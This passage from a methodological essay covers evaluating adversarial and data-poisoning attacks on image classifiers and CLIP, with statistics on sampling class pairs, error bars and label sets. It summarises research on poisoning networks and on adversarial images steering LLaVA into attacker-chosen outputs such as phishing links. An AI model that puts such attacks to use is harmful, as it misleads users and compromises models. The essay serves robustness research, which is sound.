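| Feature collision, last layer | 1% | 28% |

The number of poisons also affects how much EPA matters. When gradient matching could poison 1% of the training data, it succeeded 99% of the time on ten easy dog images and 96% of the time on ten hard ones. When it could poison only 0.1%, those rates were 66% and 26%. Using many poisons can therefore hide the differences between images.

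EPA separates extreme images much better than it ranks ordinary ones. On 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, so it explained about 2% of the variation in gradient matching's success. On TinyImageNet, gradient matching succeeded on 66% and 78% of the high-EPA images for two target classes, but on only 25% and 53% of the low-EPA ones, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues expected. They attribute this to the small number of training images per class.

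Some low-EPA successes may also have happened without an attack, because a clean network may already assign the image to the target class. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations for this reason in a later analysis. They don't mention doing so when they compared high and low EPA, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated.

EPA ignores the target class, so the paper proposes two further measures of difficulty. The first, δ, is based on changing a clean network's weights in a single step, in the direction that most steeply favours the target class. δ is the size of the smallest such step that makes the network assign the image to that class. The second, τ, is a lower bound on the share of training data an attacker must poison to produce a network with those changed weights. A higher value of either should mean a harder attack. Calculating δ for all nine targets takes 1.3 seconds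 per image, compared with about 30 seconds for τ.

For each source class, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest target with the hardest. Each measure ranked the two targets correctly for eight of the ten source classes. The clearest failure was horse, where both measures got the order wrong despite the gap between success rates of 87% and 69%. A researcher could use δ to look for hard class pairs before running a compute-heavy test, but would still need to run the test.

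In the same comparison, the gap in success rate between the easiest and hardest target ranged from 7 points for cars, cats and dogs to 26 points for ships. For planes, the success rates were 74% and 57%, but the standard deviation across images was 35 to 42 points within each of those two pairs. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that the image matters more than the pair. Comparing images with pairs this way isn't quite fair, though, because half the images came from the easiest to classify and half from the hardest, which inflates the spread between images.

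### The hardest images or an average?

Xu and colleagues recommend ranking the test images by EPA and reporting an attack's success on the hardest few percent instead of its average success on random images. They argue that security has to hold in the worst case, and that an average mixes easy images with hard ones.

The worst case depends on the claim. Researchers who claim that an attack can compromise almost any image should test it on the images that are hardest to poison, but those who claim that a defence keeps people safe should test it on the easiest. A defence tested only on high-EPA planes could look effective even if it did nothing, because gradient matching fails on about half of them anyway. Xu and colleagues likewise advise defenders to protect low-EPA images first.

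It also matters whether the attacker can choose which image to have misclassified. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a luggage scanner to classify a particular bag as safe. If the attacker must use that bag, it may be a hard one to get misclassified. An attacker who can pick from several bags will choose the easiest, and the success rate on the hardest images would then greatly understate the danger.

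An average over random images and class pairs simply measures how likely the attack is to work on a case drawn at random. It doesn't require a measure of difficulty that fails on TinyImageNet, or an arbitrary decision about how many images count as the hardest. It can also show differences between attacks that fail on hard images. In one test on a different network, bullseye polytope succeeded on none of the high-EPA images but on about two thirds of the low-EPA ones, so results on the hardest images alone would make it look no better than an attack that never works.

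Xu and colleagues are right that the average success rate isn't enough. An attack that works half the time on every image has the same average as one that always works on half the images and never on the rest, but these are very different threats. A researcher who has trained several networks per case can tell them apart without training more, by reporting in how many cases the attack always succeeded and in how many it almost never did.

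For most poisoning studies, I'd make the average the main result, report the spread alongside it, and add a separate result for hard images if the paper claims the attack works on nearly everything.

Researchers should identify the hard images from the results of clean training, before running the attack. If they instead select images on which the attack failed, they will overestimate how hard those images are to attack, because some of the failures were due to chance.

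## Sampling class pairs and calculating the uncertainty

Geiping and colleagues tested ten random cases because testing every case would have taken too long. Researchers who attack test inputs choose class pairs in several other ways. Each way measures something different, so two papers can correctly report different success rates for the same attack.

### Full sweeps and random targets

A full sweep gives a success rate for every class pair, which the researcher can average in whatever way the claim requires. It can still mislead if it uses too few images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) show their attacks on every pair of MNIST digits, using one picture of each digit. They say 7 to 6 is probably the worst case, but with a single picture of a 7, nobody can tell whether the pair is hard in general or only for that picture.

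Attacking each image with every target also gives less information than the same number of independent attempts. If a researcher attacks 1,000 images with nine targets each, one unusually easy image can add nine successes. The researcher should therefore group the nine attempts on each image when calculating the error bar.

Giving each image one random target takes much less compute. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, chose targets uniformly among the wrong classes for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. Athalye and colleagues also used random targets on ImageNet. If every source class has the same number of images, the result is an unbiased estimate of the average over all class pairs.

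On CIFAR-10, this design gives each of the 90 class pairs about 111 images, enough to estimate the pair's success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. ImageNet has nearly a million pairs, so almost every pair in a sample of 1,000 gets just one image. The average success rate is still fairly precise, but one image per pair is too few to show how much the pairs differ.

A random ImageNet target class is also usually very different from the source class. More than 100 of the classes are dogs, but only one or two in every 100 random pairs would go from one kind of dog to another. We could therefore estimate the average accurately and still learn almost nothing about whether the attack can turn one breed into another.

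*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) warns that random targets make results fluctuate, and contrasts them with targets chosen by rank, such as the class to which the model assigns the second-highest probability. Choosing by rank removes some randomness, but the result applies only to targets of that rank. Testing more random pairs would reduce the fluctuation without changing what the study measures.

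Random selection loses its advantage if researchers replace targets on which the attack fails. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, tried up to five random targets per image to avoid difficult combinations. This was reasonable for testing whether the altered images also fooled other models, but it would badly inflate a targeted success rate. If an attack could reach 40% of the possible targets for every image, it would succeed on 92% of images within five tries.

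### Easiest, hardest and least likely targets

Carlini and Wagner report three results for each attack. The average case uses a random target, while the best and worst cases use the easiest and hardest target for each image. The table shows the success rate in each case for the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that changes every pixel in a single step.

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
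|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |

A paper could truthfully describe this attack as nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which column it reported. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks always succeeded in all three cases, so the size of the change is more informative for those attacks. On CIFAR-10, one of them needed an average change of 0.17 for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest.

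The worst-case result isn't the success rate for the hardest class pair, because the hardest target can differ from image to image. It also depends heavily on the number of classes. If an attack had an independent 99.9% chance of reaching each of ImageNet's 999 targets, it would reach all of them for only 37% of images.

Trying every target on ImageNet takes too long, so Carlini and Wagner describe approximating the best and worst cases with 100 random targets. Such a sample includes an image's hardest target only about 10% of the time, so it makes the worst case look easier than it is and the best case look harder.

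A common shortcut is to use the class that the model considers least likely for the original image:

y_LL = argmin_y p(y | x)

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the rule of targeting the least likely class to produce more interesting mistakes, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane. Some later papers treat it as the worst case. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) report that their improvement to existing attacks helped more with least likely targets than with random ones. The measured benefit therefore depends on which rule a study uses.

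However, the least likely class isn't necessarily the hardest to reach. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compares three rules on 100 ImageNet images.

| Target | Success rate | Average queries to the victim model |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely class | 100% | 1.02 |
| Preassigned class | 100% | 1.64 |
| Least likely class | 97% | 2.20 |

The preassigned targets already had probabilities close to zero, which may be why the least likely ones were only slightly harder. Carlini and Wagner found a similarly small difference on ImageNet with a stronger version of the gradient attack that takes many small steps, which succeeded on 99% of images with random targets and 98% with least likely ones.

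The rule also tends to choose the same few targets. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) finds a strong preference for certain classes and traces it to the selection rule. A test with 1,000 images may thus use far fewer target classes than it would if the targets were chosen at random. The least likely class for an image can also differ between two victim models, which gives the attacker a different task on each.

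### A few fixed targets

Some attacks train a separate network, called a generator, for each target class. A trained generator can alter any number of images with little compute, but adding another target takes a lot of compute because it requires a new generator. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) introduces one such attack, TTP, and tests it mainly on ten ImageNet targets taken from an earlier paper. Zeng and colleagues considered training a generator for every target too compute-intensive, so they downloaded ten that TTP's developers had released. Reusing targets makes results easier to compare, but any peculiarity of the original ten carries over into later papers.

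The TTP paper tested its attack on 49,950 images for each of ten target classes. Attacks built on ResNet-50 and used against VGG16 had an average success rate of 78.8%, ranging from 56.7% for grey owl to 94.9% for hippopotamus. The usual formula for a percentage gives a standard error of 0.06 points. If we instead treat the ten targets as a random sample of ImageNet's classes, the standard error is 3.9 points, more than 60 times as large.

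For a VGG16 trained on pictures with altered textures, the rate averaged 30.3% but ranged from 1.3% to 69.6% across individual targets. The standard error over targets was 7.3 points.

The researchers also tested 100 targets. They divided ImageNet's classes into 100 groups of ten and say they drew one target at random from each. The table shows success rates averaged over four victim models for attacks built on ResNet-50. GAP and CDA are earlier attacks that also use generators.

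| Attack | Ten targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 64% | 53% |
| CDA | 69% | 56% |
| TTP | 80% | 74% |

The original ten targets were evidently easier than average. The ranking of the attacks didn't change, but TTP's lead over CDA grew from 10 points to 19. All ten original targets are also among the 100, which would be extremely unlikely in a random draw, so the researchers probably kept them on purpose. The other 90 must then have been slightly harder than the averages for all 100 suggest.

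Some studies use only one target per dataset. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, designed a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image to make models choose a particular class. For their main results, they used class 8 in every dataset (ship in CIFAR-10, bicycle in CIFAR-100 and hen in ImageNet). Using the same number everywhere makes cherry-picking less likely, but with one target per dataset, the study can't measure how much results vary between targets.

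On CIFAR-10 they also tried five other targets, with average success rates between 90% and 98%, and concluded that the attack is robust to the choice of target. That conclusion may hold for CIFAR-10, where they tested six of the ten classes, but the results are weak evidence about CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, which have many more possible targets.

### Sampling by similarity

To make sure that a sample includes pairs of similar classes, a researcher can sort the pairs into groups by similarity and draw some at random from each. This is called stratified sampling. The overall average must then weight each group by its share of all pairs.

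Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of attempts between similar classes, 70% between moderately similar ones and 50% between distant ones. If these groups make up 5%, 25% and 70% of the pairs, the average over all pairs is 57%. A researcher who tested the same number of pairs from each group and didn't weight the results by each group's share of all pairs would report 70%.

Stratifying by similarity makes the average more precise only if similarity predicts attack success. Jia and colleagues found very small differences in CLIP similarity between successful and failed attacks, so stratifying their image pairs would probably have added little precision. It would still have let them report a separate result for similar images, which a random sample may contain too few of.

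### The variance of an average over class pairs

Suppose a researcher draws m class pairs at random and attacks n different images for each. Let p be the mean of the true success rates over all pairs, and B their variance across pairs. Sampling the pairs and sampling the images both contribute to the standard error of the researcher's average success rate.

First take a single random pair with true success rate q. Its observed rate varies for two reasons:

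- The true rate differs from pair to pair, with variance B.
- The n images are a sample, which adds a variance of q(1 − q)/n for that pair.

To average q(1 − q) over all pairs, we need the mean of q², which is p² + B. The average is therefore p − p² − B, or p(1 − p) − B. The variance of one pair's observed rate is

B + (p(1 − p) − B)/n

Averaging m independent pairs divides this by m:

Variance of the mean = B/m + (p(1 − p) − B)/(mn)

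More images per pair reduce only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the researcher tests more pairs.

Suppose the mean success rate is 60% and the true rates for the class pairs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so p = 0.6 and B = 0.0625. With a total of 1,000 attacks divided among five pairs, the variance is 0.0625/5 + 0.1775/1,000, or about 0.0127, which gives a standard error of 11.3 points. The table shows other ways to divide about 1,000 attacks.

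| Class pairs | Images per pair | Standard error | Usual binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 11.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 8.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 3.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 90 | 11 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/N) for N attacks, gives the same standard error in every row because it ignores the pairs. It is correct only in the last row, where every attack uses a new random pair. With five pairs, the 1,000 attacks give only about as much information as 19 independent ones. Using 10,000 images per pair instead of 200 would lower the standard error only from 11.3 to 11.2 points.

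These figures apply when a dataset has far more pairs than the researcher tests. For a dataset with M pairs in total, the first term should be multiplied by (M − m)/(M − 1). For 50 of CIFAR-10's 90 pairs, this lowers the standard error from 3.8 to 2.7 points. For all 90, the first term is zero and the standard error is 1.3 points.

In practice the researcher doesn't know B, but can calculate the standard error as S/√m, where S is the standard deviation of the observed rates. Suppose the rates for five pairs are 90%, 80%, 70%, 35% and 25%. Their mean is 60%, S is 28.5 points and the standard error is 12.7 points. With only five pairs, a 95% interval extends about 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, so it runs from 25% to 95%. The binomial formula would give 57% to 63%.

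The observed rates vary more than the true ones because chance affects each of them. To estimate B, the researcher should subtract the average of q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1) from S², where q̂ is a pair's observed rate. This correction matters most when there are few images per pair. In the example with B = 0.0625, five images per pair would give observed rates a standard deviation of about 31 points instead of 25. With one image per pair, the researcher can't estimate B.

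The best number of images per pair also depends on cost. If starting a new pair costs k times as much as attacking one more image, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

n = √(k (p(1 − p) − B)/B)

With the same values of p and B, the best number of images is about two if adding a pair takes no more compute than adding an image. If each pair required a new generator that took as much compute as attacking a million images, the best number would be about 1,700. By that standard, 49,950 images per target is far more than TTP needed, though the extra images may have taken very little compute.

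### Pairs that share a class

The formula assumes that the researcher draws the pairs independently. Cat to ship and dog to ship aren't independent, because if ships are hard to reach, both pairs will have low success rates. Each pair's success rate combines a source effect, a target effect and a pair effect, and their variances add up to B if the effects are independent. Cat to ship and dog to ship share a target effect, so testing both doesn't average it out.

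Suppose the variances are 0.02 for sources, 0.03 for targets and 0.0125 for particular pairs, which add up to 0.0625 as before. A researcher tests nine random sources with one random target, using about 1,000 images in total. The variance is 0.03 + (0.02 + 0.0125)/9, plus a little for the images, which gives a standard error of 18.4 points. Nine independent pairs would give a standard error of 8.4 points. The nine sources give a good estimate for that target but provide little information about other targets, however many images the researcher adds.

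The next table compares four ways to choose about 100 pairs from a dataset with 100 classes, using ten images per pair. The figures are approximate and use the same three variances.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All possible sources, one target | 17 points |
| Ten sources, each with the same ten targets | 7 points |
| 100 random pairs | 2.8 points |
| 100 pairs, each class once as source and once as target | 1.7 points |

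A researcher can easily produce the balanced design in the last row by arranging the classes in a circle in random order and using the next class in the circle as each one's target. Each class is then the source once and the target once, so the source and target effects average out over the dataset. Only the choice of pairs and images still causes sampling error.

If a study has already used the same classes repeatedly, the researcher can correct the standard error afterwards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for language-model tests in which several questions belong to one group, and it works for attacks too:

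SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of attempts, s_ic is the result of attempt i in group c (1 for success, 0 for failure) and s̄ is the overall success rate. If attempts in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When pairs share both sources and targets, the researcher can calculate the squared standard error three times, grouping attempts by source, by target and by pair, then add the first two results and subtract the third.

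This correction is unreliable with only a few groups, and with a single target it can't estimate the target effect at all. For small tests with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. With five or ten targets, this model should give intervals that better reflect the uncertainty, but their width will depend partly on what the researcher assumes about the distribution.

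### When class pairs count as a sample

Psychologists faced a similar problem. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested people on a short list of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing another 500 people could confirm the difference for those 40 words, but the researcher may just have picked easy nouns. Clark argued that the statistical test should treat both the words and the people as samples. In a robustness study, class pairs correspond to the words and images to the people.

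Researchers don't always need to add uncertainty for class pairs. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the decision depends on how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment, and that similar results within a group aren't enough to justify an adjustment. If a researcher tests all 90 CIFAR-10 pairs and makes a claim only about those pairs, the choice of pairs adds no sampling error, but the choice of images still does.

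Testing every class pair in a dataset removes the sampling error only for those pairs. If a researcher claims that the attack works on photographs of any objects, CIFAR-10's ten classes are a small, nonrandom sample of the possible classes. Testing all their pairs can't show how well the attack would work on other classes, for example at making a classifier label a chair as a table.

The formulas also can't correct for a biased choice of pairs. If a researcher picks the five pairs on which an attack works best, their rates will probably be close together, so the standard error will be small. An error bar for untested pairs is meaningful only if the researcher chose the tested ones at random, or at least without regard to how well the attack worked on them.

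### The chance of missing hard pairs

A sample of pairs can give an accurate average and still include none of the few pairs on which the attack almost never works. Suppose 5% of all pairs resist the attack. The chance that m random pairs include none of them is 0.95^m. For ten pairs, that chance is 60%, and a researcher needs 59 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

CIFAR-10 requires somewhat fewer pairs because it has only 90 in total. If five of them resist, a random sample of ten has a 55% chance of missing all five, and a sample of 40 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

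Finding no resistant class pairs in a small sample is weak evidence that none exist. If the attack works on all ten randomly chosen pairs, up to about 26% of all pairs could still resist it, with 95% confidence. If it works on all m pairs in a larger sample, the upper limit is roughly 3/m, or 3% for 100 pairs.

These calculations assume that the researcher would recognise a resistant pair. With one image per pair, a failure could be due to chance. If the attack normally succeeds 60% of the time and the researcher tests five images per pair, it would still fail on all five for about 1% of ordinary pairs. In a test of 100 ordinary pairs, we would expect about one to appear resistant by chance, so the researcher should retest apparently resistant pairs with new images.

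Resistant pairs may also share a target. If 5% of target classes resist the attack from every source, a study with one random target will miss them 95% of the time, even if it includes every source.

### Choosing the source images

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much the choice of images alone can change a result. They took the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their models classified correctly and built adversarial examples from them with three attacks. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each and calculated, for each sample, how often the examples from one model also fooled another, counting any wrong class as a success.

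They report a gap of up to 12.5 points between the lowest and highest success rates. This is about what we would expect from random samples, although their paper's title says that image selection "heavily influences" attacks. With a true success rate near 50%, the standard error for 1,000 of these images is about 1.5 points, so the most extreme results in 10,000 draws should be nearly 12 points apart. A single sample will usually give a rate within 3 points of the true average, so 1,000 random images are enough for most purposes.

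The choice matters far more if it isn't random. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted the images by how close the two most likely classes were, measured as the ratio of their probabilities. The table shows results for projected gradient descent, a standard attack. The adversarial examples were built on a large vision transformer and tested on AlexNet, an older network.

| Images | Lowest | Average | Highest |
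|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,025 | 28.1% | 34.2% | 40.4% |
| Tenth with the lowest ratio | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Tenth with the highest ratio | 85.4% | 88.2% | 90.9% |
| Middle half | 25.8% | 30.1% | 33.4% |

A researcher who happened to use only images with a low ratio could conclude that the attack almost never transfers to AlexNet, while one who used only images with a high ratio could conclude that it nearly always does.

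Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing images from both ends of the range to make results more stable. In this test, keeping only the middle half reduced the gap between the lowest and highest results from 12.3 points to 7.6, but it also lowered the average by 4 points because the remaining images no longer represented the full set. The gap also shrank more than sampling error would predict. For a result that is either success or failure, that error depends only on the average rate and the number of images, which would give a gap of nearly 11 points. A safer approach is to keep all the images and draw the right share from each part of the range.

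Even the full set of 19,025 was only 38% of the validation images, because an image was excluded if any model misclassified it. When the researchers added ordinary noise or changed the contrast, at least one model changed its prediction for about half of the remaining images. It would therefore be sensible to report how often random noise of the same size as the attack changes the victim model's prediction, so that readers can see how much the attack adds.

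### A protocol with a fixed seed

The following steps are for a targeted attack on one CIFAR-100 classifier, with enough computing time for 1,000 attempts. For CIFAR-10, it is usually better to test all 90 pairs, unless starting a new pair takes a lot of computing time.

1. Write down the claim, such as "the average success rate over all 9,900 class pairs, counted equally, for this model". Fix the attacker's limits and the definition of success.
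2. Develop the attack on training images only. Use a small trial there to guess p and B, then choose the number of pairs and images. Here, 100 pairs with ten images each should give a standard error below 3 points if B is about 0.06.
3. Choose a seed before attacking any test image, for example 2026, and record it with the version of the software that generates the random numbers. Don't try several seeds and keep the best.
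4. Put the class names in alphabetical order, shuffle them with that seed and arrange them in a circle. The target for each class is the next class round.
5. With the same random-number generator, draw ten test images from each source class, using only images that the model classifies correctly. Save the list of images and targets, and publish it with the results.
6. Run every attempt on the list. Count crashes and timeouts as failures, and never replace a target because it is difficult.
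7. Calculate the success rate for each pair, then their mean, their standard deviation S and the standard error S/√100. This standard error is somewhat too large for the balanced design, which is the safer direction in which to be wrong.
8. Estimate B and report it with the mean. Publish the results for all 100 pairs, including those on which the attack failed completely.
9. Retest the weakest pairs with at least 20 new images each. Report these results separately and leave them out of the mean, because the researcher didn't choose those pairs at random.

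## Choosing class pairs and label sets for zero-shot classifiers

A classifier trained on CIFAR-100 always chooses among the same 100 classes, so a tester only has to decide which pairs to attack. With a zero-shot classifier, the tester also has to write the list of classes. Two people can test the same attack on the same model and images and get different success rates because one used a longer list.

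### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with captions from the internet, so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings.

To classify an image x, the user writes a description tₖ of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give the rule as

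ŷ = argmaxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

Here φ(x) is the embedding of the image and ψ(tₖ) the embedding of the description. The cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP picks the class whose description is most similar to the image. The user can add another class by typing its name.

An attacker who knows the model can treat these similarities as class scores and follow the gradient, as with any other classifier. When Schlarmann and colleagues did this on 13 datasets, changing each pixel by at most 2/255, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

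### Two meanings of "zero-shot attack"

"Zero-shot attack" can mean an attack on a zero-shot classifier such as CLIP, but some papers use it for an attack on any kind of model, with classes or data that the attacker didn't use to build the attack. A study of attacks on CLIP needs a carefully chosen label set, while a study that makes claims about unfamiliar classes needs to hold out those classes when building the attack.

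*Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) tests an attack on classes it wasn't trained on. The attack, GAKer, uses one generator for many targets. The researchers trained it on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800.

*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines which classes such attacks send images to, with 40,000 adversarial examples per attack made using only the 800 unfamiliar classes. With GAKer and CGNC, about 30% of the misclassified images landed in one of the 200 training classes. Random noise gave about 20%, as expected by chance, since 200 is a fifth of 1,000. The attacks therefore seem to push some images towards targets they had learned, although most images went elsewhere. An untargeted success rate would have hidden this problem by counting all of these images as successes.

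A researcher who claims that an attack works on new target classes must keep those classes out of the attack's training and out of any tests used to choose its settings. Holding out random classes may not be enough. More than 100 of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so a random 200 classes would include over 20 dogs on average. The generator would train on some dogs, and the held-out ones wouldn't be very new to it. Holding out all the dogs would be a tougher test.

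If the attacker's substitute model was trained on all 1,000 classes, the attacker still has information about the supposedly new ones. Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this by giving the attacker a substitute trained on different classes from the victim model's. To make a claim about new datasets, the researcher has to hold out whole datasets, including their images and class names.

Defences can also depend on the classes used to build them. TeCoA retrains CLIP's image network on adversarial examples from ImageNet, with ImageNet's class names as the label set. FARE, a defence from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses ImageNet images but no class names. It trains the network to give an altered image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one.

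With a perturbation limit of 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy on ImageNet, which both defences had trained on, was 44.3% and FARE's was 33.3%. On the 13 other datasets, TeCoA averaged 31.9% and FARE 32.4%, so TeCoA's 11-point lead disappeared.

Several of those 13 datasets still share classes with ImageNet. TeCoA beat FARE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain artworks and drawings of ImageNet classes, and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of pet breeds. Shared classes may have helped TeCoA, but they can't fully explain the results, because FARE did slightly better on STL-10, where most of the ten classes have close matches in ImageNet.

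### Why the label set is part of the result

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat to make CLIP classify it as a dog. The altered image has a similarity of 0.24 with "a photo of a cat", 0.26 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.27 with "a photo of a fox".

| Label set | CLIP's answer | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | Dog | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cat, dog, fox | Fox | Fails | Succeeds |

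The image and the model are the same in both rows. CLIP's confidence also changes. CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 and applies the softmax function to get probabilities, which gives dog 88% with two labels and 26% with three.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the altered image is more similar to the target label than to every other label. Removing other labels can therefore turn a failure into a success for a given altered image, but never the reverse. A two-label test keeps only one label besides the target, so it can overstate the attack's success on that image compared with a longer list, but not understate it.

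By contrast, adding labels makes untargeted attacks easier, because each extra label is another possible wrong answer. With only two labels, targeted and untargeted success are the same.

These rules apply to a fixed altered image. They may not hold for success rates computed only over correctly classified images, because a longer label list changes which images CLIP classifies correctly before the attack. They may also fail if the tester reruns an imperfect attack for each list.

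A two-label test is reasonable if the real system has only two classes, such as a scanner that labels bags safe or unsafe, but it is poor evidence for a claim about CLIP as a general classifier.

Adding labels can greatly reduce a zero-shot classifier's accuracy even when nobody has attacked the images. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) searched the nouns in WordNet for the three labels that would lower CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered it by 52.7 percentage points. Some of the resulting errors are debatable, since horses belong to the family Equidae and every CIFAR-10 picture is arguably a bitmap. Still, a study has to measure accuracy before and after an attack with the same label list, or it will attribute errors caused by the added labels to the attack.

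### Seen and unseen classes

Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, tested an older kind of zero-shot classifier. These models train on "seen" classes and recognise "unseen" ones from lists of attributes, such as stripes for a zebra. The table shows accuracy for one model, ReZSL, on a dataset with 40 seen and 10 unseen animal classes, before and after a five-step untargeted attack.

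| Images | Label set | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen animals | 10 unseen classes | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| Unseen animals | All 50 classes | 61.1% | 37.5% |
| Seen animals | All 50 classes | 84.8% | 0.0% |

Extra labels should only help an untargeted attack. The longer list appears to protect the unseen animals because Peng and colleagues reran the attack for the 50-class test, and the new version was less effective. Models of this kind favour the classes they trained on, so the classifier subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every seen class. The attack didn't include this penalty, so it probably pushed many images towards seen classes that couldn't win after the penalty.

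If the researchers had reused the altered images from the ten-class test on the same trained model, accuracy on the unseen animals would still have been 0%, because a wrong unseen class already outscored the right one for every image and the penalty changes neither score. The 37.5% therefore reflects a weakness of the attack, not the robustness of the model.

The 0% for seen animals is misleading in a different way. When Peng and colleagues reduced the penalty from 3.8 to 0.8 after the attack, accuracy on seen animals rose to 35.9%, while accuracy on unseen ones fell only to 31.5%. They call the original attack's success spurious. They then designed an attack that widens the gap between seen and unseen classes. Even with the best penalty, it reduced accuracy to 5.9% on unseen animals and 3.2% on seen ones.

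A defender normally couldn't find the best penalty, because that requires attacked images with known classes. The best penalty still helps a tester check whether an attack has destroyed the information in an image or just moved all the scores in one direction. For the main result, the tester should fix the label set and the penalty beforehand and let the attacker use both.

### Class pairs that researchers have attacked

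Early demonstrations on CLIP used very few pairs. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Stanislav Fort (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 images with the ten class names as the label set. His two worked examples turn a plane into a frog and a plane into a deer. He reports that flipping one class to another was generally very easy and usually took under 100 steps, but he doesn't give success rates for pairs or explain why he chose these two. Two examples are enough to show that such attacks are possible, which was his main question.

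Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images. LLaVA has no label set, so they counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. They wrote six target sentences to represent realistic harms, such as sending users to a phishing site, and tried each on 25 images. They sampled the images for five of the sentences, but for the sixth, about the side effects of a vaccination, they hand-picked images of patients or syringes that already suited the target.

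With a limit of 2/255 and 10,000 steps, the attack on LLaVA with the original CLIP succeeded every time. With 500 steps, the average success rate was 59.3%, and the attack succeeded on 7 of 25 images for a command to send an email and on all 25 for an insult to the user. These large differences between targets appeared only with the weaker attack, and a tester who had tried it with only the insult would have reported 100%.

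The versions of FARE and TeCoA trained with a limit of 4/255 withstood all 150 attempts at that limit. This is good evidence that they resist the six target sentences, but weaker evidence about other targets. Even if the six had been a random sample, up to 39% of all possible targets could be vulnerable, with 95% confidence.

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) covered far more pairs with a much simpler attack. They wrote the name of a wrong class, chosen uniformly at random, on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and every ImageNet validation image. For example, they wrote "mortarboard" on a picture of toilet paper. On average, CLIP did 34.7 percentage points worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

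As with Dong and colleagues' random targets, the CIFAR-10 version is large enough to report every pair separately, but the ImageNet version has only one image for nearly all of its roughly 49,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues' 2026 test on newer commercial models has the same limitation, because each of its 1,000 pairs consists of just two images.

### The wording of the descriptions

According to *CHiLS* (2023), CLIP classifies images significantly better if the user puts the class name into a phrase that resembles a caption, such as "A photo of a {}.", instead of using the name alone. Many researchers average the embeddings of several phrases. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 templates for each class.

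An attacker may not know the exact class names a classifier uses. Fort tested whether attacks still work in that case by building adversarial examples with one set of class names and classifying them with another. With the new names, CLIP classified the plane it had labeled a "frog" as a "toad", and it matched the plane altered to look like a deer with "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Fort adds that attacks transferred much less well to vague descriptions like this, but he doesn't say how often they worked.

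Wang and colleagues compared the usual 80 descriptions with ones that a search algorithm had optimised for accuracy. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with attacks limited to 8/255, changing the wording altered robust accuracy by at most 4 points across six CLIP models and ten attacks. Better wording is therefore unlikely to be much of a defence. However, an average over 1,000 classes could hide larger changes for particular pairs, especially if one of the class names is ambiguous, such as "crane", which could be a bird or a machine.

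A tester should say whether the attacker knew the exact class descriptions. If so, the result applies to that wording. To claim that the attack works however the user phrases the classes, the tester needs to build the adversarial examples with one wording and classify them with several others.

### The 13-dataset and 16-dataset suites

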